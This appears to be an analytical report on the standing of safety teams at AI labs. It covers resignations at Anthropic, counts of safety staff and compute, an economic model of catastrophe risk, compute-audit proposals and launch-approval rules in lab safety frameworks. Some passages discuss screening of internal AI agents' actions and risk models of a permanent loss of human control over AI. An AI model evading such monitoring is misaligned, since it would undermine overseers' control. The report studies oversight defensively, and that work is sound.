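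Placing safety staff inside product teams can help, since they can join a project early and not have to argue for changes three months before release. It also means they report to managers who have product targets to meet. Whether Meta's former team gained influence this way is unknown.

Over the next two years, the main contest for status at Meta was between groups that built models. Yann LeCun, who later shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, had founded the company's research lab, FAIR, in 2013. FAIR's researchers published openly and largely chose their own problems. They built the first Llama language model, but a separate product group took over later versions. After developers reacted badly to Llama 4 in April 2025, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg looked outside the company for help.

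That June, Meta agreed to pay about $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, which prepares training data. It also hired Scale's 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the new Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta reportedly offered some researchers more than $100 million to join. The core group of new recruits, TBD Lab, was to build the next frontier model.

In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, across FAIR, product teams and infrastructure, but none from TBD Lab. Wang told staff that a smaller organization would need fewer conversations to make decisions and that each person would have more responsibility. In November LeCun announced that he was leaving to start a company. In January 2026 he told the Financial Times that Wang had no research experience and that nobody should tell a researcher, least of all LeCun himself, what to do.

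LeCun was among the most honoured scientists in the field, but that didn't protect his lab. He had long argued that language models would never reach human-level intelligence, while Meta was spending billions on them. Jerry Tworek was in a similar position at OpenAI when he asked for chips to pursue an approach the chief scientist didn't favour.

The recruits also quarreled with the product side. The New York Times reported in December 2025 that two senior executives, Chris Cox and Andrew Bosworth, wanted Wang's group to use Facebook and Instagram data to improve the company's feeds and advertising, while Wang wanted to catch up with OpenAI and Google first. Each of these groups depended on Zuckerberg, who holds a majority of Meta's votes and can move money between them as he likes.

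Little of this involves safety staff. If FAIR had been a safety lab, critics would probably have treated the layoffs as proof that Meta despised safety.

### Anthropic: where safety has the most standing

If safety teams lose internal disputes mainly because colleagues look down on them, they should lose least often at Anthropic. Its founders left OpenAI partly over concerns about safety, so they don't need to be told why it matters.

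Concern about the dangers of AI also seems to increase with rank. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to oversee AI systems, wrote of AI developers that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Marks was posting in a personal capacity. But employees who worry about AI could still admire the pre-training team more than the people who work on safety.

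The work that safety researchers at Anthropic have been able to do is better evidence. Mrinank Sharma, who led the company's safeguards research team, wrote in his resignation letter that he had helped develop defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and put them into production. Hawley (2026) reprints the letter in *A 'World in Peril'*. Many of the ethics staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed never got a product team to put their work into production. Rivals also value such experience. Dylan Scandinaro, a safety researcher at Anthropic, left in early 2026 to become OpenAI's head of preparedness.

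At Anthropic, safety researchers' chips and salaries depend on growth in product revenue, which gives the people responsible for that growth a strong claim on the same chips. In February 2026 the company's revenue was running at $14 billion a year, and it said the rate had grown tenfold in each of the previous three years, according to *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). "The pressure to survive economically, while also keeping our values, is just incredible," Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He added that Anthropic made things harder for itself by doing what he thought was more safety work than its rivals.

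Even a respected safety team can't do everything itself. Many of the safety goals Anthropic has published require people in different departments to coordinate. For instance, a plan to stop thieves from copying a model changes how researchers work day to day. Lawrence and Lorsch would call this a problem of integration, and it remains even when people in every department are worried about AI.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic describes pacing within a company as a series of decisions that put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict. Two employees who resigned in 2026 raised doubts about whether a company in Anthropic's position can keep to that rule.

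### What Sharma and Coxon said

Sharma left in February. He wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" in himself, in society, and inside Anthropic, where people "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

The letter is also full of praise, and Sharma thanked his colleagues for qualities including "a willingness to make difficult decisions and stand for what is good". He did not identify any launch that should have been delayed or any safeguard that managers had refused. His worries extended well beyond AI to a set of connected global crises, and he hoped to study poetry. He was especially proud of his work on internal transparency mechanisms meant to help the company live up to its values, which suggests he thought it needed some help doing so. Beyond that, the letter is good evidence that a senior safety researcher felt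 the pressure, but weak evidence that the company overruled safety concerns in any particular case.

Anthropic told CNN (2026) that it was grateful for Sharma's work, but that he was neither its head of safety nor in charge of its broader safeguards. The correction is fair, because he led one research team and some readers thought he led all of its safety work, but it is not a response to what he wrote about pressure.

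Jacob Coxon, who worked on pre-training research rather than on a safety team, resigned publicly from Anthropic on 8 September. He had moved there from OpenAI earlier in the year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays an interview in The Wall Street Journal. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. In his view, staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while staff at Anthropic understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no rival would behave as responsibly.

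He criticized Anthropic but found its safety efforts sincere. He told Axios, for its *Scoop* (2026), that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that it would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also thought that colleagues sometimes feared OpenAI and China too much, which helped them justify pressing on.

Coxon based his forecast on four months at the company, when he may have seen little of how its leaders decide on launches. But he left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, so he gave up money to say this. He still owns shares in OpenAI, though he criticised that company at least as harshly.

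Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The company cited its tests for dangerous capabilities and its written policy on when to slow down.

Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, said that Coxon was right about how seriously people in the company take the danger, and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He considered the risk from current models low but worried about much more capable ones. He believed Anthropic was doing its best, but wrote in a post that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

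A safety leader who can write this while still in his job is probably secure in it, or at least feels secure. His statement also distinguishes supporting alignment research from solving alignment. Anthropic could give its alignment researchers everything they ask for and still have no solution, because the problem may be too hard to solve in the time available. In that case, whether the company waits for a solution would show its priorities.

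### Does status secure priority?

| Company | Who had prestige | Who controlled resources | When aims conflicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Leading researchers, including some who studied ethics | Research managers, later the head of Google DeepMind | Managers blocked a critical paper, and later delayed others that might help rivals |
| Microsoft | Unclear | Executives who wanted OpenAI's models in products | The company closed the design team and kept the central office |
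| Meta | FAIR, then Wang's recruits | Zuckerberg | The new lab escaped cuts that hit FAIR |
| Anthropic | Safety researchers alongside model-builders | The founders, who depend on revenue and investors | Safety prevailed in some costly decisions, but the company kept racing |

Prestige didn't protect Gebru or LeCun when they disagreed with the people in charge. Anthropic's leaders say they agree with their safety researchers, so the company is a better test of how much influence status can give researchers.

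*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, covers an autumn 2026 dispute between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, over what sort of company Anthropic is. The exchange includes much of the evidence on each side. Amodei listed decisions that had involved some sacrifice for the company, including very strict filtering of biology questions, a delay to its Mythos model, a clash with the Pentagon and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Calvin listed an in-house chip team, deals for $500 billion worth of compute, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a weaker safety policy. Amodei challenged parts of Calvin's list but conceded that one could suspect an ulterior motive behind each item on his own list.

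Most of the decisions Amodei cited limited who could use a model or what they could do with it, while most of Calvin's examples concern how fast Anthropic builds the next one. The division isn't perfect, since delaying Mythos slowed the company down, but it suggests that Anthropic gives up revenue for safety more readily than it slows down in the race with other companies.

Anthropic's weaker policy is the clearest case of competition overriding safety. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause development of risky models in cases where it has no lead over competitors. A spokesperson said the company had always expected to revise the policy as the field changed, according to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*. *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* (Goldman, 2026) attributes the revision to competition,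 and the new condition supports this explanation because it refers to competitors directly. The revision did not follow a sudden loss of respect for safety staff among their colleagues at Anthropic.

Competition can't be the whole explanation either. If it were, companies in the same race would behave alike, but Anthropic has accepted disadvantages that some rivals have not, such as its recent delay to pre-training. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it, according to Mathur. He called the six-week delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often a few months apart and Chinese models trail American ones by six to 12 months. It would use up nearly half of Anthropic's lead over a rival three months behind, and between 12 and 23 per cent of its lead over a Chinese lab.

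The timing weakens this test. Two months earlier, Amodei had called on the industry to slow down and Altman had agreed (WYSO, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*, 2026). Anthropic may have delayed partly because it expected its main rival to be slower too.

High regard for safety can also make people more willing to race, which was Coxon's complaint about his colleagues. A company whose employees think it is unusually careful has a moral reason to stay ahead, since the alternative is that someone careless gets there first. Calvin's list includes a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". Bad relations between the companies strengthen the argument. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's messaging about its own Pentagon deal as "safety theater", and a person who believes that about a rival will be reluctant to let it lead.

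The argument for staying in front may still be correct. A lab with a frontier model can study dangers that others can't yet see, and governments are more likely to listen to it. But the same argument could justify staying in front indefinitely, because Anthropic's staff will nearly always trust some competitor less than themselves.

People inside the labs increasingly want someone else to decide when to stop. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter asking for tools to slow down automated AI development. Anthropic's spokesperson asked for a "lawful, verifiable" way for the industry to pace its releases together. Executives and researchers believe they can't safely slow the race on their own, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). This position suits companies preparing to sell shares, because they can sound responsible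 while they wait for others to act. Some sceptics suspect that talk of extinction is a way to make products seem powerful, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

An agreement that bound every leading lab would help to distinguish between the explanations. If competition is holding Anthropic back, it should use the extra time for the work its safety researchers have been asking for, such as longer tests and more alignment work before each new model. If it spent the time mainly on products, the respect its safety staff enjoy would mean less than it appears to. Coxon is optimistic that the labs can coordinate, and thinks the attack on Hugging Face has made an agreement between American companies more likely.

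## Counting people, papers and computing power

If a company's leaders care about safety as much as they say, the share of its staff and computing power that goes to safety should reflect that. Counting also lets us compare companies without relying on anyone's memory or motives. But the results can vary severalfold depending on what is counted as safety work.

### Safety staff

In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson published what she called a rough estimate of how many people work on safety at the leading labs, in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short commentary on her column, gives the numbers as about 373 full-time safety staff, or 3.4 per cent of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's company xAI.

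According to Mentat, Olson didn't define a safety job or disclose how she counted them. The term could cover alignment researchers, red teamers, content moderators and policy staff, or only some of them. Part-time work also complicates counting, since little more than a third of the people in Microsoft's 2023 count of responsible-AI staff were full-time.

The companies also differ widely from the average. Mentat cites reports of about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. If both figures are part of Olson's total, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had about 170 between them.

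The 11,000 employees presumably include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters. If half of the employees don't build or study models (a guess, for illustration), the 373 people would make up nearly 7 per cent of the technical staff.

These figures also go out of date quickly. OpenAI reportedly planned to nearly double its workforce in 2026. If it did so and kept 200 safety staff, their share of the workforce would nearly halve. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, nearly half the total Olson counted for all four labs six months earlier. That headcount is consistent with published revenue figures. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives revenue of $6.6 million per employee, and thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts total revenue over the same 12 months at about $35 billion.

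If Olson's average of 3.4 per cent applied, about 180 of the 5,300 people would work on safety. The transfer of more than 100 employees that Anthropic announced in November would then increase the safety staff by more than half, but many of them were moving to security and monitoring, which Olson may not have counted as safety work.

### Papers

Publications are easier to find than staff lists but are a worse guide to how much safety work a company does. In 2024 Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, counted 80 papers on safe AI development from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The count covers January 2022 to July 2024, so it is out of date, and it ended before Google DeepMind's scientists complained of tighter rules on publishing.

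Such rules can distort a count even when nobody's work changes. Suppose a lab writes 100 papers a year, 20 of them about safety. If it starts keeping 60 of its capability papers secret so that rivals can't copy the methods, safety's share of its publications rises from 20 per cent to 50 per cent.

Secrecy can also make paper counts understate safety work. A safeguards team that finds a new way around its own filter has good reason not to publish it. Evaluators report much of what they learn in system cards, which a count of papers leaves out. Papers are also hard to classify by title, because one about making models more reliable could belong under safety or capabilities.

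### Anthropic's week in July

The most detailed compute figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026. The paper proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their compute, and it includes Anthropic's own figures for each.

Between 13 and 20 July, about 6 per cent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and evaluations as examples of what the company meant by safety.

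News reports differ on what a second figure, 12 per cent, measures. Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, describes it as the share of compute for AI-conducted research that went to safety. Infobae and Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה* describe it the same way. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead describes it as the share of R&D compute that went to AI-driven work of any kind. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, writes that between 6 and 12 per cent of the company's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research.

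Soni's reading is very probably correct. Three outlets read it the same way within about a day of the announcement, while EconoTimes published more than a month later. Ghaffary's range also makes sense only if both numbers are safety shares. Her word "monitoring" fits less well, because alignment and interpretability are research.

If AI-led research devoted 12 per cent of its compute to safety and the average for all research was 6 per cent, the rest must have devoted less than 6 per cent. For example, if AI-led research used a quarter of all R&D compute, the rest would have devoted 4 per cent to safety. One possible reason for the lower share is that people still direct the largest training runs, which use the most chips.

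Anthropic's figures cover only one week. If a large training run had doubled the R&D total the following week, the safety share would have fallen to 3 per cent even with every safety experiment still running. The company also used "best-effort" labels to sort its workloads, according to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026). Anthropic expects the figures to change if labs agree to slow down, and it plans to let outside evaluators monitor the figures.

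### A share of what?

The 6 per cent is a share of R&D compute only, and much of a lab's compute is used to serve customers. If a lab used 40 per cent of its compute for R&D and 6 per cent of that for safety research, safety research would take up 2.4 per cent of the lab's total compute.

This leaves out monitoring. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, and the company screened every action before it was carried out. That came to more than a billion decisions in a month, of which it blocked about one in 47,000. Labs also run classifiers on customers' requests. In an example disclosure in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, give these classifiers 4 per cent of all compute.

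Suppose the hypothetical lab also uses 4 per cent of its compute for monitoring and a tenth of its R&D compute for work that improves models' safety and capabilities equally.

| What counts as safety | Calculation | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 6% of 40% | 2.4% |
| Safety research and monitoring | 2.4% + 4% | 6.4% |
| Safety research, monitoring and dual-purpose research | 2.4% + 4% + 4% | 10.4% |

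The share of this lab's compute used for safety can truthfully be given as about a fortieth or as a tenth, so a critic could cite the lower figure and the lab's press office the higher one.

One argument for leaving monitoring out of a count of safety compute is that including it can make a rise in sales look like a new commitment to safety. A lab with twice as many customers needs roughly twice as much compute to screen their requests. The argument for including it is that blocking a dangerous request may prevent more harm than an experiment on a model that doesn't exist yet.

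The 40 per cent is invented too. Gan cites estimates that R&D took about 60 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. For OpenAI, the estimates are about three-quarters in 2024 and half in 2025. If Anthropic's July figure applied to the 60 per cent, safety research would take 3.6 per cent of all compute. This is only a rough guide, because it combines a figure for one week with an annual estimate for a different year, and chip time with dollars.

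Even a small share of computing spending can be a lot of money. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* in The Indian Express. A 2.4 per cent share for safety research would have been about $215 million. Anthropic spent $2.33 billion in the same period of 2025, and a constant share would have given safety research nearly four times as much money in 2026. So a safety team can run bigger experiments even if its share shrinks.

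OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge had a different base, so setting it beside Anthropic's 6 per cent of one week's R&D would be misleading.

### Work that makes a model safer and easier to sell

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which began as safety work at OpenAI, also made ChatGPT pleasant enough for millions to use. The chips used for such work can be counted under either safety or capabilities.

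Anthropic counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability research, and called its figures conservative for that reason. Dean and Larsen propose a stricter rule that counts all compute with any positive effect on capabilities as capability compute. A project that was nine-tenths safety would count as capability work under their rule, but presumably as safety work under Anthropic's.

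Their strict rule suits its purpose of checking whether a lab has really slowed down. A lab under pressure to do less capability research would be tempted to rename some of it, and the rule makes that harder. But the rule is a poor measure of how much safety work a lab does, because it could exclude most of the alignment work that has ever reached a product.

Staff have their own reasons for choosing a label. Ethics staff told Ahlawat and colleagues that they got safeguards accepted by presenting them as product improvements. Such a team may call the same project "product quality" when it wants a launch manager's help and "safety" when the company is compiling its disclosure.

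A low share of compute also doesn't necessarily mean that safety is a low priority. Infobae notes Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs less compute than training huge frontier models. A researcher who studies the inside of a finished model may need only a few chips but several months of thought, while pre-training uses an enormous cluster for weeks. If safety researchers got all the compute they asked for and it came to 2 per cent of the total, that share would not be evidence of neglect.

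Refused requests for computing power would be better evidence than safety's share of it, because they show what happened when safety teams and other teams wanted the same chips. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly asked for more computing power and was repeatedly turned down. But counting refusals can understate the problem, because researchers who expect to be turned down may design smaller experiments instead of asking. Their work may then seem to need few chips partly because they have adapted to having few.

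Figures for staff and computing power are more useful together. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) want companies and third parties to track how researchers spend their time and what share of R&D spending goes on capital, such as chips, rather than wages. Their main concern is automation, including whether it speeds up capabilities more than safety. If a lab had 10 per cent of its researchers on safety but gave them 2 per cent of its R&D compute, outsiders who saw both figures would at least know to ask whether the work needed little compute or the team was short of it.

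### Taking chips from customers or from research

If a regulator wants a lab to do more safety research, the compute has to come from either serving customers or capability research. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model to compare the two options.

In Gan's model, a lab's compute doubles every six months. At "full speed", the lab gives 50 per cent of its compute to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers. It takes 18 months to go from an AI that can automate coding to one that outperforms the top human experts. Research speed is proportional to the square root of the compute used, so halving capability research's share cuts its speed to about 71 per cent of what it would have been. This delays the expert-beating AI by only 4.1 months, because the slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

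The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. The danger per month is

hazard = (h + k × pace of progress) × e^(−S)

where h is the danger of having a model of a given capability around for a month, k is the danger of each step up in capability, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. More knowledge shrinks both kinds of danger. Slower progress gives knowledge more time to build up before the strongest models arrive, but it also means more months of exposure at each level. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

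When safety's share of compute is 5 per cent, half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute because it comes from sources such as watching deployed models. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share. Nearly tripling that share, to 14.8 per cent, therefore makes safety knowledge grow about 36 per cent faster.

The regulator tries to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible under two limits. No capability may arrive more than 12 months late, and customers may lose at most 11.5 per cent of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months. Gan values services by the square root of the compute behind them. If all the extra compute for safety is taken from customers at a steady rate, their share falls from 45 per cent to 45 × (1 − 0.115)², or 35.2 per cent, which leaves 14.8 per cent for safety.

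| Rule | Research | Safety | Customers | Simulated probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75.0% |
| Customers pay at a steady rate | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Customers pay, mostly early | 50% | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52.1% |
| Research pays at a steady rate | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% |

Early safety work does more good because its results protect everything that follows. Customers also lose less, because the models they can't use are weaker and the lab has fewer chips.

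The better source of safety compute, customers or research, depends on how many of the research chips customers can use once the final model is finished. If customers can use all of them, they lose a great deal with every month of delay, so it is better to take the safety compute from customers now. If customers can't use them, delay does much less harm and the safety compute should come from research, as in the last row of the table. In the baseline, research is the better source if customers would end up with less than 63.5 per cent of the compute.

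Whether research is worthwhile depends on which plausible assumptions are used. If capability research takes more than about 64 per cent of compute, research should be worthwhile regardless of what customers can use. According to Gan, Anthropic's accounts show that paying customers took at most 38 per cent of compute spending in 2025 and 27 per cent in the first half of 2026. That leaves at least 62 per cent for everything else in 2025, a minimum just below the cutoff, and at least 73 per cent in the first half of 2026. Those remainders include free users and the company's internal use, so research's share could still be below 64 per cent.

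Another important assumption is how quickly extra service loses its value to customers. If it loses value faster than Gan's square root implies, taking chips from customers does more harm, and it becomes better to take them from research. If it loses value much more slowly, the chips should come from customers even when they couldn't use those that finished research would free. A larger limit on lost services also favours taking compute from research, because each additional chip taken from customers hurts them more than the last.

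The probabilities are assumptions or simulation results, not measurements. The starting risk of 75 per cent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause at the start would cut that risk to 40 per cent. If the starting risk is 25 per cent instead, the best early-spending rule that takes chips only from customers lowers it to 14 per cent, and the 63.5 per cent threshold does not change. The baseline also assumes that the danger ends when the final model is finished. In a version where the danger continues, a fixed rule with the same limit on lost services leaves the probability of catastrophe at about 99 per cent.

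The comparison between customers and research is more useful than the percentages, but it also depends on assumptions. Gan models a single lab with no ambitions of its own and treats the threat from a rival as a fixed deadline, so the model can't explain why a real lab gives safety 6 per cent of its R&D compute instead of 15.

Anthropic says in its prospectus that demand for compute has historically exceeded its capacity and that it is "first and foremost a research lab". Gan infers that the company holds back chips it could sell to customers because it values them more in research. If so, safety teams at Anthropic may compete for chips more with capability research than with product teams. OpenAI's disputes over chips looked similar.

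Classifying projects also matters in the model, where a regulator would gain a lot from knowing which ones advance both safety and capabilities. In the variants where safety work doesn't also advance capabilities, a fixed rule chosen without knowing how well safety research works raises the probability of catastrophe by at most 1.13 percentage points over an informed choice. When it does, the increase is 7.2 to 10.7 points, because such work speeds up the final model and changes how much safety is feasible for the regulator.

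### Auditing compute shares

Regulators can enforce a compute share only if someone can check it, and labs don't yet keep the accounts needed for that. Anthropic runs its compute as one pool and assesses it "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", according to passages Gan quotes from the prospectus. The White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 commits them to independent audits of their controls but sets no amount of compute for safety research. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, found that evidence about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies; Anthropic's 6 per cent figure is one of them.

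Dean and Larsen propose a procedure in four steps:

1. The company logs every workload, with its chip type, its chip-hours and the person or account responsible. For research jobs it also keeps the code and datasets, and for AI agents it records which jobs they started.
2. It converts the hours on old and new chips to a common unit. It then sorts the workloads into capability and non-capability work, using AI and human reviewers, and estimates how much compute sat idle.
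3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen non-capability projects. Projects that use more compute are more likely to be in the sample.
4. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

The disclosure would first go into the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of frontier developers. Dean and Larsen want it to move soon to a channel such as financial reports, where false statements carry real liability. They expect chief executives and boards to check the numbers much more carefully if they could be punished for getting them wrong.

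The random sample of projects is a sensible way to discourage relabelling, because an outsider who reads 30 descriptions can judge whether "non-capability" work looks like safety research or like a new training method under another name. But an auditor can't read transcripts from customers whose agreements stop the company from keeping their data, and a company could run capability research on computers outside the audited system. Dean and Larsen warn that staff can misclassify work without intending to deceive, since those who know which category looks better will tend to put doubtful cases there.

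They don't think the basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. With extra checks, they argue, an auditor could keep the error to about 6 per cent, which would be good enough for their main purpose. In their example, capability work takes 66 per cent of compute without a slowdown and 20 per cent with one, and an error of about 6 per cent couldn't hide that 46-point gap.

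Safety research is harder to measure because its share of compute is so small. In the example without a slowdown, non-capability R&D takes only 4 per cent of compute, and some of that may not be safety work. If the 6 per cent error means six percentage points of total compute, an audit could miss the entire category. To find out whether a safety team's share had doubled, an auditor would do better to examine that team's own jobs and the chip requests that managers turned down.

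## Who may delay or stop a launch under the companies' written rules

A safety team with few chips can still have a lot of influence if a launch can't go ahead without its approval. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangers the company tests for and what it must do before releasing a dangerous model. Outsiders can learn from these documents who holds formal authority over a launch.

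Such authority comes in several forms:

- Consultation: the people deciding must ask for a team's information or opinion.
- Advice: the team makes a formal recommendation, which the people deciding must consider but may reject.
- Delay: the launch has to wait until the team has finished its work.
- Veto: the launch can't happen without a particular person's or group's agreement.
- Appeal: someone who loses the argument can take it to the board, over the chief executive's head.

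An appeal to the board may be more effective than a power to delay a launch if the board is willing to overrule the chief executive, but otherwise it may have very little effect.

### A launch at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing danger, for instance by helping a novice make a known biological weapon, while one at the Critical threshold creates a danger with no precedent.

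Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that may be High in biology. Under version 2 of the framework, from April 2025, the decision to launch it goes through these steps:

1. Evaluators run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, to find out what an attacker could get from it. They put the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reads the report. It can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold or that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive", such as tests by outside experts.
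3. If the model has crossed the threshold, staff compile a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the harm could happen, the safeguards against each, how well they work and how much risk remains.
4. The group recommends the launch, asks for more evidence, or recommends stronger safeguards or a more limited release. It aims to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision and can accept the remaining risk.
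6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

A launch would normally wait while the advisory group asks for more tests, but OpenAI's leaders can decide without the group. OpenAI says the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Leaders also appoint its members for one-year terms and choose its chair, so anyone who keeps holding up launches may not be reappointed. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, OpenAI did not name the members in the framework. This makes it hard to tell how many of them have launch targets of their own.

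The rule for Critical models is stricter, requiring OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. This leaves executives less room to accept a risk, though somebody still has to judge that a model has reached the threshold. In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model, and it paused work on the model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that less than two weeks later, the company said it was rewriting the framework because most of it dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building.

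OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers smaller disasters, including single incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Under it, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. For who makes deployment decisions, it refers readers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework that gives the chief executive the final decision.

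Since the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI has also required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes these reviews and cites the holding back of GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of slowing down to meet the company's safety standards. A compulsory review gives the reviewers some power to delay. However, OpenAI writes only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, so the group might not see every one.

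### The board's power at OpenAI

The first version of the framework already allowed OpenAI's board to reverse executives' decisions (*OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions*, The Star, 2023). Altman led the board's safety committee for part of 2024, so he helped oversee his own decisions. He left the committee that September, apparently because of concerns about conflicts of interest, according to Fortune (2024). Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

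The committee gained more power in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business. The company agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee, whose members don't report to the chief executive, could halt a release even if the model met the framework's thresholds. Soon afterwards, Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could request delays, but he declined to say whether it had ever stopped a launch or demanded changes to one.

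A committee of part-time outsiders depends on employees to tell it when something is wrong. Under the Preparedness Framework, the committee can demand reports from executives, and any employee can raise concerns about violations or about how the company applies the rules. But members of the advisory group who lose an argument have no special route for taking it to the board.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

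Anthropic gives one person, its Responsible Scaling Officer, more formal authority over safety than OpenAI gives its whole advisory group. The officer approves training and deployment decisions covered by Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The officer also handles reports that the company has broken its own rules and must promptly tell the board about serious cases.

Under the May 2025 version of the policy, evaluators compiled their findings, which other safety staff could criticise. The chief executive and the officer then decided together whether the model needed stronger safeguards and whether it could be released. Anthropic shared the decision with its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, its outside oversight body.

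Because both had to approve, the officer had something close to a veto. Jared Kaplan, who took over the role in October 2024, is also a co-founder and the chief science officer. He can probably refuse Amodei more easily than a safety manager on a one-year appointment can refuse Altman. But he also helps run the research that the policy restricts, so his role is not an independent control function, which would check others' work without answering to them. An officer from outside research would be more independent but might find it harder to get others to listen.

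A veto under a policy is also weaker if the company can change the policy first. Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the trust. In May 2025, days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply to that model, so that the standard no longer covered theft by certain sophisticated insiders. The change may have been realistic, because few companies could stop such insiders, but it meant that nobody could hold up the launch for failing to meet the earlier standard.

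### What the February 2026 rewrite changed

In the first version of the policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with their capabilities. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, has a much narrower promise to delay if Anthropic has a significant lead over competitors and its leaders think the risk of catastrophe is significant.

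Anthropic replaced some of its fixed requirements with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists public goals, and with Risk Reports every three to six months. Outsiders review some of these reports. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks every developer should do.

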